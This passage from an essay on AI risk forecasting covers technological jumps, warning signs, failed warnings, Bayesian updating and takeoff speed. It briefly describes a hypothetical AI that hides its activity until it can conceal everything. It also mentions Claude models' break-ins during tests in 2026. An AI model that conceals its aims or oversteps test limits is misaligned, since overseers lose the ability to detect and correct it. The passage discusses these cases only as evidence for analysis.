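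A bigger problem is that the study measured jumps in years of progress. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a year of progress multiplies it by about ten, and ten years would multiply it by about ten billion. A model that went from one-day tasks to two-week tasks overnight would be only about a year ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts would not count it as even a small jump. Yet it could easily surprise a developer who tests every six months. The priors of 4% and 14% apply to enormous jumps, and the study can't show how common smaller ones are.

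### Steady progress and a sudden crossing

A danger can also arrive suddenly without any jump in the underlying technology. In 1903 the Wright Flyer could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. Planes improved in speed and range, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who watched only the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing would have seen no sign of aircraft until one broke it.

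Someone who tracked the range of planes would have foreseen flights across the ocean. Grace argues that people could have forecast the missile's jump too. A missile that coasts for most of its flight needs a certain speed to cover a given distance, so anyone following rocket speeds could have worked out when rockets would be fast enough to cross an ocean. In both cases, the useful sign was a steady rise towards a known requirement.

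Alexander makes the same point about AI with an imaginary scale of intelligence on which a system triples its score every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a test. When it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate never changed, so a historian who later found the right scale could call the process gradual. One commenter on Sempere's post objected to the whole idea of continuity for this reason, arguing that almost anything looks continuous if one searches the archives long enough, but that what matters is whether decision-makers could see it coming.

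Yudkowsky adds a case in which the AI itself hides the warning signs. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing would be caught if it acted, so it has a reason to wait until it can hide everything. A small gain in ability could then produce a large change in behaviour. If this is possible, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of safety as models get better at concealment, because a dangerous model becomes less likely to reveal itself.

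Steady progress therefore supports neither side by itself. It makes a warning possible only if people measure the right quantity and know what value is dangerous. Aviators knew how far a plane had to fly to cross the Atlantic, but AI developers have no equivalent figure for most dangerous abilities.

### What failed warnings show

People often add that others have warned about AI before and nothing happened. Alexander answers this in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with a story about an experimental drug. A doctor says that 100 mg may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor says the same about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and the patient takes each dose and is fine. The patient then dismisses the doctor as a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

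The doctor never made a false prediction, because saying that a dose might be unsafe doesn't mean that it will be. Each safe dose showed that the lethal dose was higher, but the next dose was also larger. Alexander sees warnings about AI the same way. People worried about models trained with 10^23 operations, then 10^24, then 10^25, and each time the next model used more.

Alexander contrasts this with someone who says before every election that the winning party will abolish democracy. The chance of that doesn't rise towards certainty with each election, so repeated failed predictions should count against the person. How quickly they do so depends on the probability the person gave. The table starts with a 50% belief that this probability is right and a 50% belief that there is no risk.

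| Chance of disaster the warner gave each time | Belief in the warner after 3 quiet rounds | After 10 quiet rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | Almost none |

Three rounds without trouble barely count against a warning that put the chance of trouble at 2% per round, but they almost refute one that put it at 90%. Warnings that gave no number are hard to score, so supporters can easily remember them as 2% and critics as 90%.

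Doctors know that every drug is toxic at some dose, and Alexander similarly says that it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous. But that doesn't show how steeply the hazard rises from one model to the next. In the earlier example of ten quiet models, the upper limit on the risk from the next one was 26% if the hazard was constant and 95% if it doubled each time. If the hazard rises by 10% with each model, the limit is 39%, so the quiet record is still quite informative. Alexander has shown why failed warnings need not discredit caution, but people who use the argument to dismiss the record altogether need evidence that the hazard is rising fast.

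### Counting both results

The conservation of expected evidence requires anyone who would count a sign as bad news to count its absence as at least slightly good news. Joe Carlsmith applies this rule to both sides in a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk. He recalls overhearing a worried researcher say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, which Carlsmith says is "not how it works".

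Harms comes close to this position. He cites bad behaviour by several AI models as evidence against alignment, then says he wouldn't believe language models were aligned even if everything seemed fine. These claims can be consistent. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a model is misaligned, and expects to see bad behaviour 90% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. Seeing bad behaviour should raise their confidence to 99%, and seeing none should lower it to 70%. They would still think the model was probably misaligned, but it would be inconsistent to stay at 95%.

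Yudkowsky's 2017 essay does better on this test. He counted AlphaGo as evidence about how far general methods would go, and said that another AI winter, a period of falling funding and interest, would point the other way. He also gave significant probability to AGI arriving with little visible sign outside the leading project. The absence of visible signs can't make that scenario less likely relative to AGI being far off, but it should lower the probability of an arrival with more warning.

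Sceptics have a matching obligation to account now for evidence they might see later. Carlsmith notes that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that the probability they give a claim will later grow x-fold, since otherwise the average of their possible future probabilities would exceed their present one. Someone at 1% should think it less than 50% likely that they will ever reach 2%. The same limit applies to someone who will take AI risk seriously only when a leading journal publishes a paper that does. If they think such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise their probability to 1%, they should already be at 0.1% or higher.

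Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. He had given a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed, but he expected to be much more frightened than that once he saw such AI. His 5% estimate was therefore too low from the start.

The absence of a sign can also raise the estimated risk, if the sign would have been reassuring. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace about people in a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is lethal, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see an all-clear notice a mile ahead. When they reach that point and see no notice, the risk rises to 10%. They could have predicted that it would probably rise, but not that it would rise to 50%.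 An AI winter would have been a similarly reassuring sign, and its absence since 2017 should have made people who thought one likely somewhat more worried.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that critics of AI safety have no standard argument or single text to answer. That makes it harder to hold people who worry about AI to their predictions, but each person can still say which results would change their estimate.

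### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree about how often abilities arrive abruptly, how long a warning the gradual ones give, and what counts as a sign. The worked example that began with a 40% chance of "soon" shows how much the first two matter. The good test below comes from that example and misses 20% of gradual arrivals. The weak test misses half but is otherwise the same.

| Share of "soon" that is abrupt, before testing | "Soon" after a good test finds nothing | "Soon" after a weak test finds nothing |
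|---|---|---|
| 4% (past jumps, corrected for selection) | 13% | 26% |
| 14% (past jumps, uncorrected) | 17% | 27% |
| 33% (Christiano's chance of a fast takeoff) | 23% | 30% |
| 80% (invented) | 34% | 36% |

The choice of prior makes a large difference when the test for warning signs is good. But even people who expect gradual progress should take the danger seriously if the test is weak. They can't dismiss it based on the history of technology alone, because they also need reason to think that someone would have noticed any warning signs.

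Whether trouble would have shown itself by now depends partly on the length of the warning interval. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates the time from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that can do all of them. If AGI arrives by 2100, it gives a 10% chance that this takes less than three months, 25% less than a year and 50% less than three years. So even if everyone could recognise the 20% mark, a yearly review might miss the whole interval in a quarter of cases. Starting from 20% of AI research tasks instead gives more time, with a 10% chance of less than a year. Alexander's review, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

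Numbers are less useful for deciding what counts as a sign. Someone could call the Claude models' break-ins during tests in 2026 the kind of near miss that Bentham's Bulldog expects, or argue that recklessness in a badly configured test doesn't count as one. Anthropic released new models afterward, so if these were near misses, they didn't lead to the shutdown that his 60% depends on.

People can reduce such arguments by naming the signs beforehand. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed some, which he called canaries. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post about his proposal, objects that there may not be enough time between when these signs appear and when AGI arrives. A useful sign therefore needs an estimate of how much warning it gives.

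Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said that scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. Within months, a new method had reached about 70%. The forecast had not failed but was closer to failing, and everyone could agree on this because the researcher had given a number and a date.
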